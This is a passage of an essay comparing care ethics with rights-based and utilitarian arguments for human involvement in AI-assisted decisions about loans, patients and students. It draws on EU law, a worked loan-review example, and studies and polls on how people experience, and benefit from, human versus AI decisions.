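A lender may see that an existing borrower is heading for trouble before she misses a payment. Mung and colleagues mention irregular payments and sudden drops in savings as early signs. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, suggests that AI could help firms step in earlier when customers are in difficulty. But a sales team can use the same data to find people desperate enough to accept an expensive loan. Firms should therefore keep alerts about struggling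 borrowers away from anyone whose job is to sell credit. They should also limit the data they collect, as universities should with students, because a borrower who thinks her bank is judging every purchase may be afraid to spend her own money.

When she misses a payment, the lender should first ask what happened. She may only need to move the payment date to the day after her wages arrive. A program could arrange that at midnight, which might suit someone who is ashamed to phone. If she has lost her job and become ill, she needs more than a new date. A three-month pause adds about £150 in interest to a £3,000 debt at 20% a year, unless the lender waives it. Before the pause ends, somebody should check whether she can start paying again.

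Mills writes that firms will have to say not only that a person remains "in the loop" but also what she is expected to do, what information she receives and when she can intervene. For a borrower in arrears, this could mean an employee who can read the notes from earlier calls, so that the borrower does not have to explain her illness again, and who is allowed to freeze the interest without asking a manager. The employee also needs time to listen. The FCA found that some firms had removed or adjusted the targets for call length and number of cases that apply to staff who deal with vulnerable customers.

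## What care ethics adds to arguments from rights and from welfare

Unless lenders are obliged to employ someone with the time to listen and the power to freeze interest, a borrower in arrears needs luck to reach such a person. Besides care ethics, two kinds of argument try to establish that obligation. Arguments from rights hold that people are entitled to human involvement in decisions that seriously affect them, even when it is expensive. Arguments from welfare hold that organisations should involve humans when doing so makes people's lives go better overall, and otherwise leave them out. Someone who accepts either kind of argument could agree with much of what care ethicists say about AI, which raises the question of what care ethics adds.

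### What European law guarantees

The best-known right of this kind is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. People have a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of credit can. The article makes exceptions when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also protect the person's interests, but the article does not explicitly require it to provide for human intervention.

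A bank could get around the word "solely" by employing someone to approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related arrangement in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay and supplied the scores to banks. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get a full explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

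A decision can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a human is involved at the end of the process. The court did not say how much independent judgement the bank's employee would need to exercise to take it outside the article, which care ethicists would want to know.

Legislators may soon change the article. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed recasting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal also made clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, urges legislators in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) to leave the article unchanged, because the change could make automated decisions easier to justify in contracts. A May draft from the Council of the European Union (2026), which represents the member states' governments,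 restored the "right not to be subject" and kept the right to human intervention. Barczentewicz (2026) regrets this in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, writing that the wording preserves SCHUFA's reading of the article as a prohibition in principle, and that the point about contracts now appears only in a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks must wait until the European Parliament agrees its own. Until the reform passes, the existing article applies.

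Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review places education and credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second.

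Article 14 gives patients, students and borrowers no rights, although another article entitles some people to an explanation of the AI's part in a decision. The overseer described in Article 14 monitors the system and may never meet the people it affects. A nurse who asks a patient how he is coping at home does something valuable that Article 14 does not require.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

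Defenders of such rights often appeal to dignity. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, regard personal data as "emanations of the person" and object to reducing people to data points. They want some limits on high-stakes automation to apply even when a person has nominally consented. But a human official who adds up points on a form also reduces people to data points, and it is not obvious whether a careless official or an accurate machine treats the applicant with more respect.

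In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right to have a human make the state's decisions about a person. He considers four possible justifications for such a right: humans might be more accurate across the whole population; people might have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons; machine decisions might be too poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the individual; and automation might harm people other than the one the decision concerns. He finds that none of these supports a general right. He instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court, and thinks it would usually be a better answer to worries about due process, privacy and discrimination.

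Statistical calibration is a property of groups. If a model assigns a 12% risk of default to each of a thousand applicants and about 120 of them default, it is well calibrated for that group. Some of the thousand may still have been very safe and others almost certain to default, so good calibration does not show that the model is right about a particular applicant.

In *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2023), Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule suits a particular person merely because it is accurate in general. The decision-maker should apply the rule only after taking due care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception. How much care is due depends on the possible harm, so a trivial decision may need only a cursory look. Cen and Raghavan propose considering how much the rule takes account of the individual,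 how uncertain its prediction about her is, and how badly a mistake would hurt her.

This proposal is the closest of the rights-based ones to care ethics, because it requires attention to a particular person. It also gives some guidance on where to direct that attention, which care ethicists rarely do. But it doesn't require a human in every case. A lender's software could request another bank statement whenever its estimate was very uncertain. The duty also ends once the decision-maker has good reason to think that the rule fits the person. A woman whom the lender correctly judges unable to repay is not an exception to the rule, but she may be in more trouble than someone who is.

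### Patients as fellow workers

The arguments so far give little guidance on what the human should do. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* offers an answer based on the work of the Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill. O'Neill describes people who reason together as "fellow workers". None of them may settle a question by power alone, and each must try to understand the others and see the point of what they say. The article proposes that doctors treat patients as fellow workers in interpreting a model's output.

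Besides saying what she prefers, a patient can help the doctor think by asking why the program's recommendation is right for her, even if she knows little medicine. The doctor then needs a reason other than that the program produced it. The article presents such questions as a remedy for automation bias. Telling doctors about the bias or making them more accountable has done little to prevent it. Patients' questions might do more, because people tend to reason more carefully when they know they will have to give reasons but don't know what kind. This is a hopeful inference, and the article cites no trial in which patients' questions made doctors less deferential to a program.

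The proposal also changes what counts as evidence. Some programs predict whether a patient will misuse opioids, and a mistaken score can lead a doctor to deny pain relief to someone who needs it. The doctor may be tempted to dismiss the patient's account as something she would say whether or not she was in pain. A doctor acting as her fellow worker would take it seriously as information about her pain.

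O'Neill, a Kantian, considers people's circumstances when she applies principles. She points out that bargaining that is normal between equals may coerce someone vulnerable. Care ethicists who say that Kantians apply principles without looking at the case are therefore unfair to her. She also denies that a doctor can trade one principle against another, since obtaining excellent consent from patients does not make up for treating them badly. Noddings, who wants carers to begin by listening, could accept nearly all of this.

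The two approaches differ more over patients who cannot reason with their doctor. The article acknowledges that many patients have limited capacity, and says that co-reasoning must fit with other concerns and will take different forms in different settings. Care ethicists do not see these patients as a difficult special case, because their theory starts from dependence. If a man with advanced dementia grows calmer when a nurse dims the light, she has learned what he needs even though he has given her no reason. Even a patient who can reason may at times be too frightened to want to. The article stresses that fellow workers do not take on liability for the outcome, but a frightened patient may want to leave the reasoning to others too.

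### When a utilitarian would keep the human

A utilitarian has no objection in principle to a decision made without a human, because utilitarians judge a decision by how well everyone's life goes as a result. On this view, a nurse should check each sepsis alert if more patients survive when she does, but the hospital should give her more useful work if her checks only delay the antibiotics. It takes experiments to find out whether human checks help, and the answer may differ between a hospital and a bank.

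*Ethical and Responsible AI in Education* (2025) describes utilitarians as judging educational software by measures such as engagement, average performance and dropout rates. A model can become more accurate for a group as a whole while systematically misclassifying students whose language or way of thinking is unusual. A utilitarian may accept this as a reasonable trade-off, but a Kantian would object that the school is using those students for the benefit of the rest.

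Welfare arguments can take account of more than a student's engagement score. If software holds back a dyslexic boy for years, his loss counts in full and could outweigh small gains to many classmates. A utilitarian can also count the comfort of talking to a person, the skills nurses lose when they stop practising them, and what a reviewer learns about the model. For example, if an adviser discovers that the model misjudges night workers and somebody corrects it, every night worker who enrols afterwards benefits.

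Sometimes, though, relying on software produces more welfare overall. Suppose a university replaces its advisers with software and spends the savings on teaching. Two hundred more students pass each year, but twenty whom an adviser would have persuaded to stay now drop out. Unless dropping out is far worse than failing, a utilitarian will approve. The twenty can reasonably complain that nobody talked to them. Anyone who sides with them owes an explanation to the two hundred who would otherwise have failed.

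### Five refused applicants

A hypothetical loan shows how the approaches can diverge. A lender earns €150 if the borrower repays and loses €1,200 if she defaults. It breaks even when the probability of default, p, is about 11.1%, the solution to 150 × (1 − p) = 1,200 × p. Its model estimates an applicant's risk at 12%. The lender refuses her because its expected loss from default, €144, exceeds its expected gain from repayment, €132.

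It would cost €15 for an underwriter to ring the applicant and review the refusal. The underwriter might learn that the gap in the applicant's earnings was maternity leave. Suppose one in five refused applicants turns out to have an 8% risk of default. A loan to her is worth €42 to the lender (138 minus 96) and, say, €100 to her after allowing for the chance that she defaults. The model may still be well calibrated, because if the other four applicants each have a 13% risk, the average for the five is exactly 12%.

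Nobody knows in advance which refusal is mistaken, so the lender has to review all five to be sure of finding it, which costs €75. The lender gets back €42 and loses €33, but the borrower gains €100, so total welfare rises by €67. A lender that wants only profit will not hold the reviews, but a utilitarian regulator would require them. The case for requiring them is stronger if €100 matters more to a poor borrower than to the lender's shareholders.

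The result depends heavily on how many refusals are mistaken. With the other figures unchanged, 100 reviews would have these effects:

| Refusals that prove to be an 8% risk | Lender's gain or loss | Change in total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 in 100 | +€180 | +€4,180 |
| 20 in 100 | −€660 | +€1,340 |
| 10 in 100 | −€1,080 | −€80 |

The lender would review refusals voluntarily only if more than about 36% of them were mistaken, but reviewing them raises total welfare whenever more than about 11% are. A utilitarian therefore has a reason to compel the lender to review when the share of mistaken refusals is between those figures, and would let it stop reviewing when the share is below 11%.

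The underwriter can also make mistakes. If she approves one of the 13% risks as well, the lender can expect to lose another €25.50, and the borrower may end up with a debt she cannot pay.

The right to human review does not depend on this arithmetic. All five applicants would have it even if only one refusal in a hundred were mistaken. But the right helps only those who use it. If two of the five ask for a review, and good risks are as likely to ask as the others, there is a 60% chance that the mistaken refusal is among the three who do not ask.

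A care ethicist would also ask what the lender owes to the four applicants it still refuses. Each has had her review, and the lender has judged each correctly, but the underwriter now knows why they wanted the money. One may need a boiler repaired before winter, and another may be borrowing to pay off an earlier loan. Suppose that helping each of them find a grant or a debt adviser costs another €10. If the help achieves nothing, the welfare gain falls from €67 to €27. If it spares one of them a winter without heating, it is probably worth far more than the €40. A utilitarian would want to estimate the benefit before paying for the help. A care ethicist would say that learning about the need already gives the lender some responsibility, though not a duty to grant the loan.

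### What is distinctive about care?

Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, argues that care ethics reveals wrongs that a purely utilitarian or deontological (duty- and rights-based) analysis would miss. One example is a self-driving car that minimises expected deaths by sacrificing its passenger, who never agreed to this. Another is a companion robot that responds to a lonely old woman's moods but displaces human contact and leaves her worse off. But a Kantian would object to the missing consent, and a utilitarian to the woman's loneliness. Parks would let passengers choose in advance whether the car should protect them or minimise harm overall, which a defender of rights might also suggest.

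Parks is more convincing when he writes about attention. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her six seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had suppressed emergency braking unless the safety driver intervened. The driver was not paying enough attention. Any moral theory can condemn the death, but Parks, following Held, locates the failure earlier, in a system where nobody noticed a vulnerable person. Such inattention can last for months before it hurts anyone. A utilitarian who counts risks would worry about it too, but care ethics makes it the first thing to look for.

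The quality of attention also matters when the outcome is the same. Two underwriters might refuse the same applicant for the same good reason, one after reading her letter and asking about her new job, the other after only glancing at her score. If the reply is identical and she never learns the difference, a utilitarian can say only that the second underwriter will probably make more mistakes in future. A care ethicist would say that the second has already failed her. O'Neill would probably agree, so this point is not unique to care ethics. But a carer also tries to notice what the applicant cannot put into words, whereas a Kantian listens mainly to what she says.

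Care ethics differs most clearly from rights-based arguments when nobody has made a claim. A borrower who pays on time by leaving her heating off has no refusal to contest, and neither does a student whose low risk score has kept her adviser from calling. Even people who have something to contest may be unable to do so because, as Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues observe, they can hold rights on paper without the understanding or practical leverage to use them. Kant recognised a duty to help others, but it leaves us considerable freedom about whom to help and how much. Care ethics assigns responsibility more definitely, to those the person already depends on, such as her lender or adviser. A utilitarian would count the borrower's suffering from the cold in full, but somebody has to discover it first, so utilitarians have their own reason to pay for the attentiveness that care ethicists recommend.

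Care ethics also requires attention to the person after a decision has been reviewed. A right to human intervention is satisfied once a competent person has reconsidered the case and replied. Tronto would have someone find out afterwards whether the need remains, and for Noddings there is no caring relation until the person cared for has responded. Lawmakers can require some follow-up, as Britain's Consumer Duty does by making firms monitor outcomes, and a utilitarian would support any follow-up that did enough good. But a care ethicist regards even a correct and well-explained decision as unfinished, which neither lawmakers nor utilitarians have to do.

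Care ethics therefore seems to me less of a rival to the other theories than some of its defenders suggest, since a broad-minded Kantian or utilitarian could adopt most of its recommendations. It is more useful as an account of what a person involved in the decision should do, because a reviewer who knows only that she must respect rights or maximise welfare may not think to ask whether the applicant's heating is on. Parks suggests that AI should serve as a "care prosthesis", which extends a carer's attention as an artificial limb restores movement. A model that points an adviser to a silent student fits this description well. The comparison is less helpful for a program that also talks to such students better than the adviser would.

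### Claims and queues

Care ethics gives a neglected person little that she can enforce. A court can determine whether a reviewer had the authority to change a decision and whether the applicant received reasons, but it would struggle to establish whether the reviewer had listened. A legislature can require a qualified person to make the decision, as some American states do when insurers refuse treatment. If it also required that person to be attentive, insurers would probably have reviewers confirm on a form that they had listened to the patient.

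People most need rights when those who should care for them have stopped caring. A loan applicant who depends on the lender's kindness has to be grateful and perhaps likeable to get a review, but if she has a right to one, she can get it even if she is rude. For this reason, Held's decision to give justice priority in law makes sense. A right to review can also lead to a first conversation between the applicant and a reviewer, who may learn of a need she never thought to mention.

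The other gap in care ethics is about how to divide scarce attention. Suppose an underwriter has one free hour. She could help the four refused applicants, ring some of the forty borrowers in arrears, or look for borrowers who are paying on time but going without food. The borrowers already depend on the lender, which may be a reason to put them before the applicants, but care ethics offers no clear way to choose among them. Tronto would have the institution bring staff and recipients together to argue about needs, but this settles only who should take part in the decision.

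The other theories have more to offer here, though each of their answers has a drawback. A utilitarian would spend the hour where it does the most good, perhaps on borrowers who need only a new payment date, and might never reach the man whose debts would take a week to sort out. The lender could follow Cen and Raghavan and give more scrutiny to cases where a mistake would do more harm, which would favour him but leave less time for the others. Dividing the hour equally would give each of the forty borrowers in arrears a minute and a half. A lender could reserve most of its staff's time for the borrowers they can help most and some for those in the deepest trouble, but it would have to justify the split by appealing to fairness and benefit.

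## Experiments and surveys on how people experience human and AI decisions

Care ethicists assume that patients and students can tell when somebody has taken an interest in them. A lender that pays an underwriter to phone borrowers in arrears makes a similar assumption, that they will notice the difference between her attention and a program's. Psychologists have tested this by varying who makes a decision, or who supposedly wrote a message, and asking people how they feel about it. The results partly support the assumption, but people sometimes rate a machine's reply above a clinician's, and some would rather no human noticed them.

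### The fear of being treated as average

In a study reported in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered about 200 business students a stress assessment. 40% signed up when told that a doctor would carry it out, compared with 26% when told that a computer would. The researchers attribute the difference to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine is less able than a person to take account of someone's unusual characteristics and circumstances.

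In later experiments, Longoni and colleagues found that people who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical AI more strongly. The worry that AI would overlook what is unusual about a patient disappeared when the AI only supported a human's decision, when the patient was somebody else, or when the researchers described the care as personalised. It is odd that people worried about themselves but not about others, because a program that overlooks what is unusual about one patient will overlook it in others too. A hospital could also call its software personalised without changing it, so these reactions are a poor measure of how attentive a program is.

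Critics who reanalysed the data found that people preferred a human only when both providers had performed equally well in the past, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had done better. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal. If so, a patient may want to be noticed and still choose the AI if it is more likely to be right. Similarly, in a survey described in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit, but the AI's accuracy mattered most to them.

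Esmaeilzadeh, Mirzaei and Dharanikota (2021), in *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*, surveyed 634 people in the United States online. They used six scenarios, in which a patient with an acute or chronic illness saw a physician in person, was treated by a physician who used AI, or was treated by AI instead of a physician. The scenario affected people's trust, their worries about communication and liability, and their willingness to use the service. It made no significant difference to their expectations of error or social bias. Some concerns about AI remained even when a physician was in charge of it.

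Wagner cites this experiment as evidence that people trust AI-only care less because they miss human empathy and accountability. The result on errors gives him some support, since it suggests that people were not simply afraid of more mistakes. But the participants only read about visits. Such scenarios, which psychologists call vignettes, let researchers change one detail and hold everything else constant, but they cannot show how a patient feels after a rushed appointment with a real doctor or after six months of talking to a real program.

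People may also prefer human decision-makers despite doubting their fairness. In *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Rojahn and Palu (2023) surveyed 203 American adults, who preferred humans to make medical decisions but expected more cultural bias from them than from AI. A patient might expect a doctor to notice what makes her different and then treat her worse because of it.

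Patients also bring up relationships when they talk about AI at length. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* reports six focus groups in which 35 German patients, most of them chronically ill, named impersonality as one of AI's main disadvantages, along with insecure data and staff relying too much on the AI. They also praised AI for being efficient and making no mistakes, so some of them were probably imagining a rather idealised machine.

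### Percentages, refusals and acceptances

Borrowers may also feel that a formula overlooks them. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) titled their paper *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* after one such reaction. In a laboratory study with 19 people and two online experiments with 325 and 65 people, they presented invented cases, including a loan application, in which a computer made the decision and gave an explanation. Some participants thought it unfair to judge a person by generalising from others, and some found it undignified. The style of the explanation made little difference unless participants could compare several styles.

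Computers made all the decisions in this study, so it cannot show whether applicants would feel less reduced to a percentage if an underwriter had applied the same formula by hand. The underwriter would also be generalising from other borrowers.

In the ten studies of *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022), people learned that either a human or an algorithm had accepted or rejected their application, for example for a loan. Accepted applicants reacted less positively if an algorithm had made the decision. Who had decided mattered less to rejected applicants. Managers had not predicted this pattern. Yalcin and colleagues' explanation is that applicants can more easily take credit for an acceptance when a person has chosen them, but can blame a rejection on something other than themselves whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

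This is awkward for advocates of human involvement, who usually worry about refusals. If a refused borrower feels much the same about an underwriter as about software, her feelings give the lender little reason to employ the underwriter. The lender may still have a good reason, because an underwriter with discretion can correct the file or tell the borrower where to get debt advice. An accepted borrower would have enjoyed a human's approval, but she needs that help less, unless she is one of those who will have to go without heating to repay the loan.

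### The same reply under two names

People tend to rate chatbots' written replies as more empathetic than clinicians'. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and clinicians. In 13 of them, raters gave the chatbot significantly higher scores. The two exceptions both concerned dermatology. The reviewers could pool results from 13 of the 15 studies, all of which tested ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and found an average advantage for the chatbot of 0.87 standard deviations. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would score higher than a randomly chosen clinician reply about 73% of the time.

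These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do even better. The studies have two greater weaknesses. They relied on text, which leaves out a clinician's voice, face and touch, and the raters were usually standing in for patients. These raters can judge whether a reply sounds kind, but they did not ask the question and are not waiting for a biopsy result. Patients sometimes agree with them. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, describes one study in which patients rated a chatbot's answers slightly above specialists' for empathy, clarity and content. In another study in the review, fewer than half of the participants were satisfied with the care they received from AI.

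In the nine studies of *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received replies written by an AI. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They gave lower ratings if they suspected that the "human" had used AI, even though nobody had suggested this. The label made the most difference for replies that expressed shared feeling and concern.

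The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies in Howcroft's review compared different texts, whereas Rubin and colleagues changed the supposed author. Suppose raters who don't know who wrote the replies give a chatbot's reply 8 out of 10 and a hurried doctor's reply 6. If they take off one point when they learn that a machine wrote the first reply, its score of 7 is still higher than the doctor's, but if they take off three, its score of 5 is lower. In both cases, the chatbot's reply would get the highest score, 8, if it were presented under a doctor's name.

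That combination deceives the patient, but a study in *JAMA Network Open*, mentioned by eMarketer, suggests that hospitals could be tempted by it. AI-generated messages to patients were more detailed and empathetic than physicians' own, but patients were more satisfied when told that a doctor had written the message, even if this was untrue. The engineering teacher who stopped his grading tool from returning comments he had not read faced the same temptation. A hospital could avoid the deception by having a doctor read each draft and tell the patient that she used AI to write it, but Rubin's results suggest that some of the comfort would then be lost.

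Touch seems to work in a similar way. Wagner cites a review in which people found a human's touch more comforting than a robot's, even when the physical stimulation was identical. In one experiment, a robot touched people on the shoulder while they watched a stressful video. They had lower heart rates than people it did not touch, but felt no less distressed. Up to 36% said they were uncomfortable or would rather not have been touched.

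Mentioning AI can affect how people see a human. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician who was portrayed either as using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or without any mention of AI.

| AI use mentioned | Empathy | Trustworthiness | Willingness to make an appointment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.00 | 3.88 | 3.61 |
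| Administrative | 3.80 | 3.66 | 3.32 |
| Diagnostic | 3.82 | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| Therapeutic | 3.72 | 3.61 | 3.15 |

The differences from the first row are small but statistically significant, while the three kinds of AI use do not differ significantly from one another. A doctor who uses software for her paperwork might have more time to listen to patients, yet people expected her to be less empathic. They were judging only a description of a doctor, and a good first appointment might easily change their minds.

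### Students who would rather ask the computer

*AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 132 Australian university students, struggling students would rather get a hint on the screen than have a teacher come over to help. This counts against the idea that people generally feel noticed by humans and ignored by AI. The participants watched six videos of mock-up educational software. In some, the software tracked the student's gaze to measure attention or read the student's face to detect emotions, and in others it did neither. Help came either as a hint on the screen or from a teacher. After each video, the participants rated how it would affect their learning and how it made them feel.

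The students liked help aimed at their own difficulties but disliked being monitored, whether the software tracked their eyes or their faces. They preferred the computer's hints to help initiated by a teacher. Some wanted to stay in control of their learning, and some said they would be embarrassed if a teacher singled them out in front of their classmates. Of six ethical concerns, they ranked autonomy and privacy highest and benefit to learning lowest.

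A student who is stuck on a problem may therefore feel exposed by a teacher's attention. This counts against the idea that a university makes its analytics more caring by sending the alert to another person instead of the student. It does not refute Noddings, whose carer would presumably notice the embarrassment and come back after class. Han and colleagues recommend that students be able to trigger help themselves and that the software give them feedback privately before it involves a teacher.

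The study is limited because the students only imagined using software they had seen in short videos, and because the help it offered, a hint on a screen, was minor. A student about to fail the year because her father is ill might well prefer a teacher, but the experiment did not cover situations like hers.

### What the polls ask

Polls about medical AI have used much larger samples, mostly in the United States. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that 47% expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and their doctors, while 10% expected it to improve the relationship. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), a local news report, 60% would feel uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, and 30%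 would be comfortable. For insurance decisions, 46% wanted no AI involvement, and 5% would let AI decide alone.

A Gallup poll published in November 2026 seems to show the reverse. Over half of American adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override those decisions (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). Vaidya adds that patients are more open to this than their providers assume. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that patients are also more comfortable with it than doctors are.

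Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026) report in *Your doctor may already be using AI* that only one in four Americans was comfortable with a doctor using AI. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust For AI In Health Care* (2026) covers a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre, in which 42% of respondents were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Gallup, however, found that patients were becoming more comfortable with AI making clinical decisions.

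Much of this disagreement probably comes from the wording, since a provider who "relied on" AI sounds as if she has stopped thinking for herself, while one who can override it sounds as if she will catch its mistakes. Even reports of the same poll differ. Pasquini describes Americans as open to AI for tasks ranging from scheduling to diagnosis, generally with human review, but Heath (2026), in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, says they are uncomfortable with AI diagnosis even with a human in the loop.

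The polls show fairly reliably that most Americans want a human involved, but they are a much less reliable guide to how many would accept AI on given terms. They also don't show that people would be satisfied with the involvement they get. Someone who asks for a clinician to review the AI's decision may imagine ten minutes of careful thought, and might answer differently if told the review would take ten seconds. Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that patients also want openness about the use of AI in their care. Patients would not learn from a clinician's signature on a decision that AI had played a part in it.

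Pew also found that 43% of higher-income adults were comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. Poorer patients may suspect that they will be given an AI program while richer patients still see a nurse. They may also have been treated worse by hospitals and insurers. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but a hospital that automates its calls to poor patients first would be starting with the group less comfortable with AI.

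One in four American adults has used AI for health information or advice, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), though most people still prefer a provider for sensitive conversations. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) polled 1,000 adults and found that 62.9% would trust only a human to adjust their medicines. A majority said the same about emotional support. Many respondents may never have tried a chatbot for either purpose.

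The polls provide little evidence about borrowers. Han and colleagues cite research in which people accepted algorithmic decisions about what social media shows them but rejected such decisions in financial services. That general attitude does not show whether someone in arrears would rather explain her debts to a stranger at a call centre or to a program late at night.

### Feeling cared for and being cared for

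Even a perfect survey of people's feelings would not establish whether they receive care. A patient may feel looked after when nobody has taken responsibility for him, which is the danger in what Kimani calls engineered care. He may also receive good care without being aware of it. If a night nurse spots the first signs of sepsis in a sleeping man's readings and calls a doctor, she may save his life, but he could not report her attention in a survey because he was asleep. In Tronto's account, both the nurse and the person who washed his sheets have cared for him well.

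Feelings matter more to Noddings, who holds that a caring relation requires a response from the person cared for. But the participants in Rubin's studies responded warmly to a person who did not exist. Nobody was caring for them, so their ratings capture only the cared-for person's side of the relation.

People can also feel dismissed by a human. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* draws on interviews with patients about their own consultations. A 55-year-old man with stomach cancer showed his physician information from ChatGPT. The physician threw the paper down in front of him and said that ChatGPT should examine him instead. Other patients used information from chatbots but hid its source because they feared that staff would belittle them. One patient's story cannot show how common this is, and another patient's doctor reacted well and said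 that he used such tools himself. Still, the physician who threw the paper was present, licensed and accountable, and he did not listen, which is the first thing Noddings asks of a carer.

To find out whether human contact improves care, a hospital would have to measure more than satisfaction. It could randomly assign discharged patients to a call from a nurse, a call from an AI, or a call from an AI whose notes a nurse reads the same day. A week later, it could ask the patients whether they felt that somebody had noticed how they were. A clinician who did not know which call each patient had received could also examine the patients and count the infections, missed medicines and other problems that the calls had failed to pick up.

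The two results might well conflict. A patient reassured by an AI may give it the highest rating while his wound becomes infected. Another may be furious with a nurse who was right to make him come back to the hospital on a Sunday.

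## Experiments and comparisons on whether human judgement improves decisions

The argument from care assumes that a professional such as a nurse will usually add something the model lacks. A nurse who makes a patient come back to the hospital on a Sunday, for example, helps him only if she is right. To test this assumption, researchers need to compare decisions made by people alone, by AI alone and by people using AI. Most studies never test the AI alone, so they can show that people decide better with AI, but not that their involvement improves on what the AI would have decided by itself.

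### Better than people, worse than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and people using AI. People using AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI performed better alone. They did worse in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a doctor or underwriter often does. In tasks such as writing, they did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though this could have been chance.

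When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone was better, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of it. In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite research that used the same design for spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

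*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Access barely changed their scores.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

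The doctors may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions or rejected good answers, and the scores don't show which. Doctors could gain more from using a newer model, but they could also lose more by overruling it.

The same pattern appears with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People using AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The 0.35 figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

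These averages cover very different tasks, and a hospital cannot use them to predict what will happen on its own wards. The standard is also strict, because a hospital can use the better of the two only if it knows beforehand which one is better.

### Breast scans that no radiologist reads

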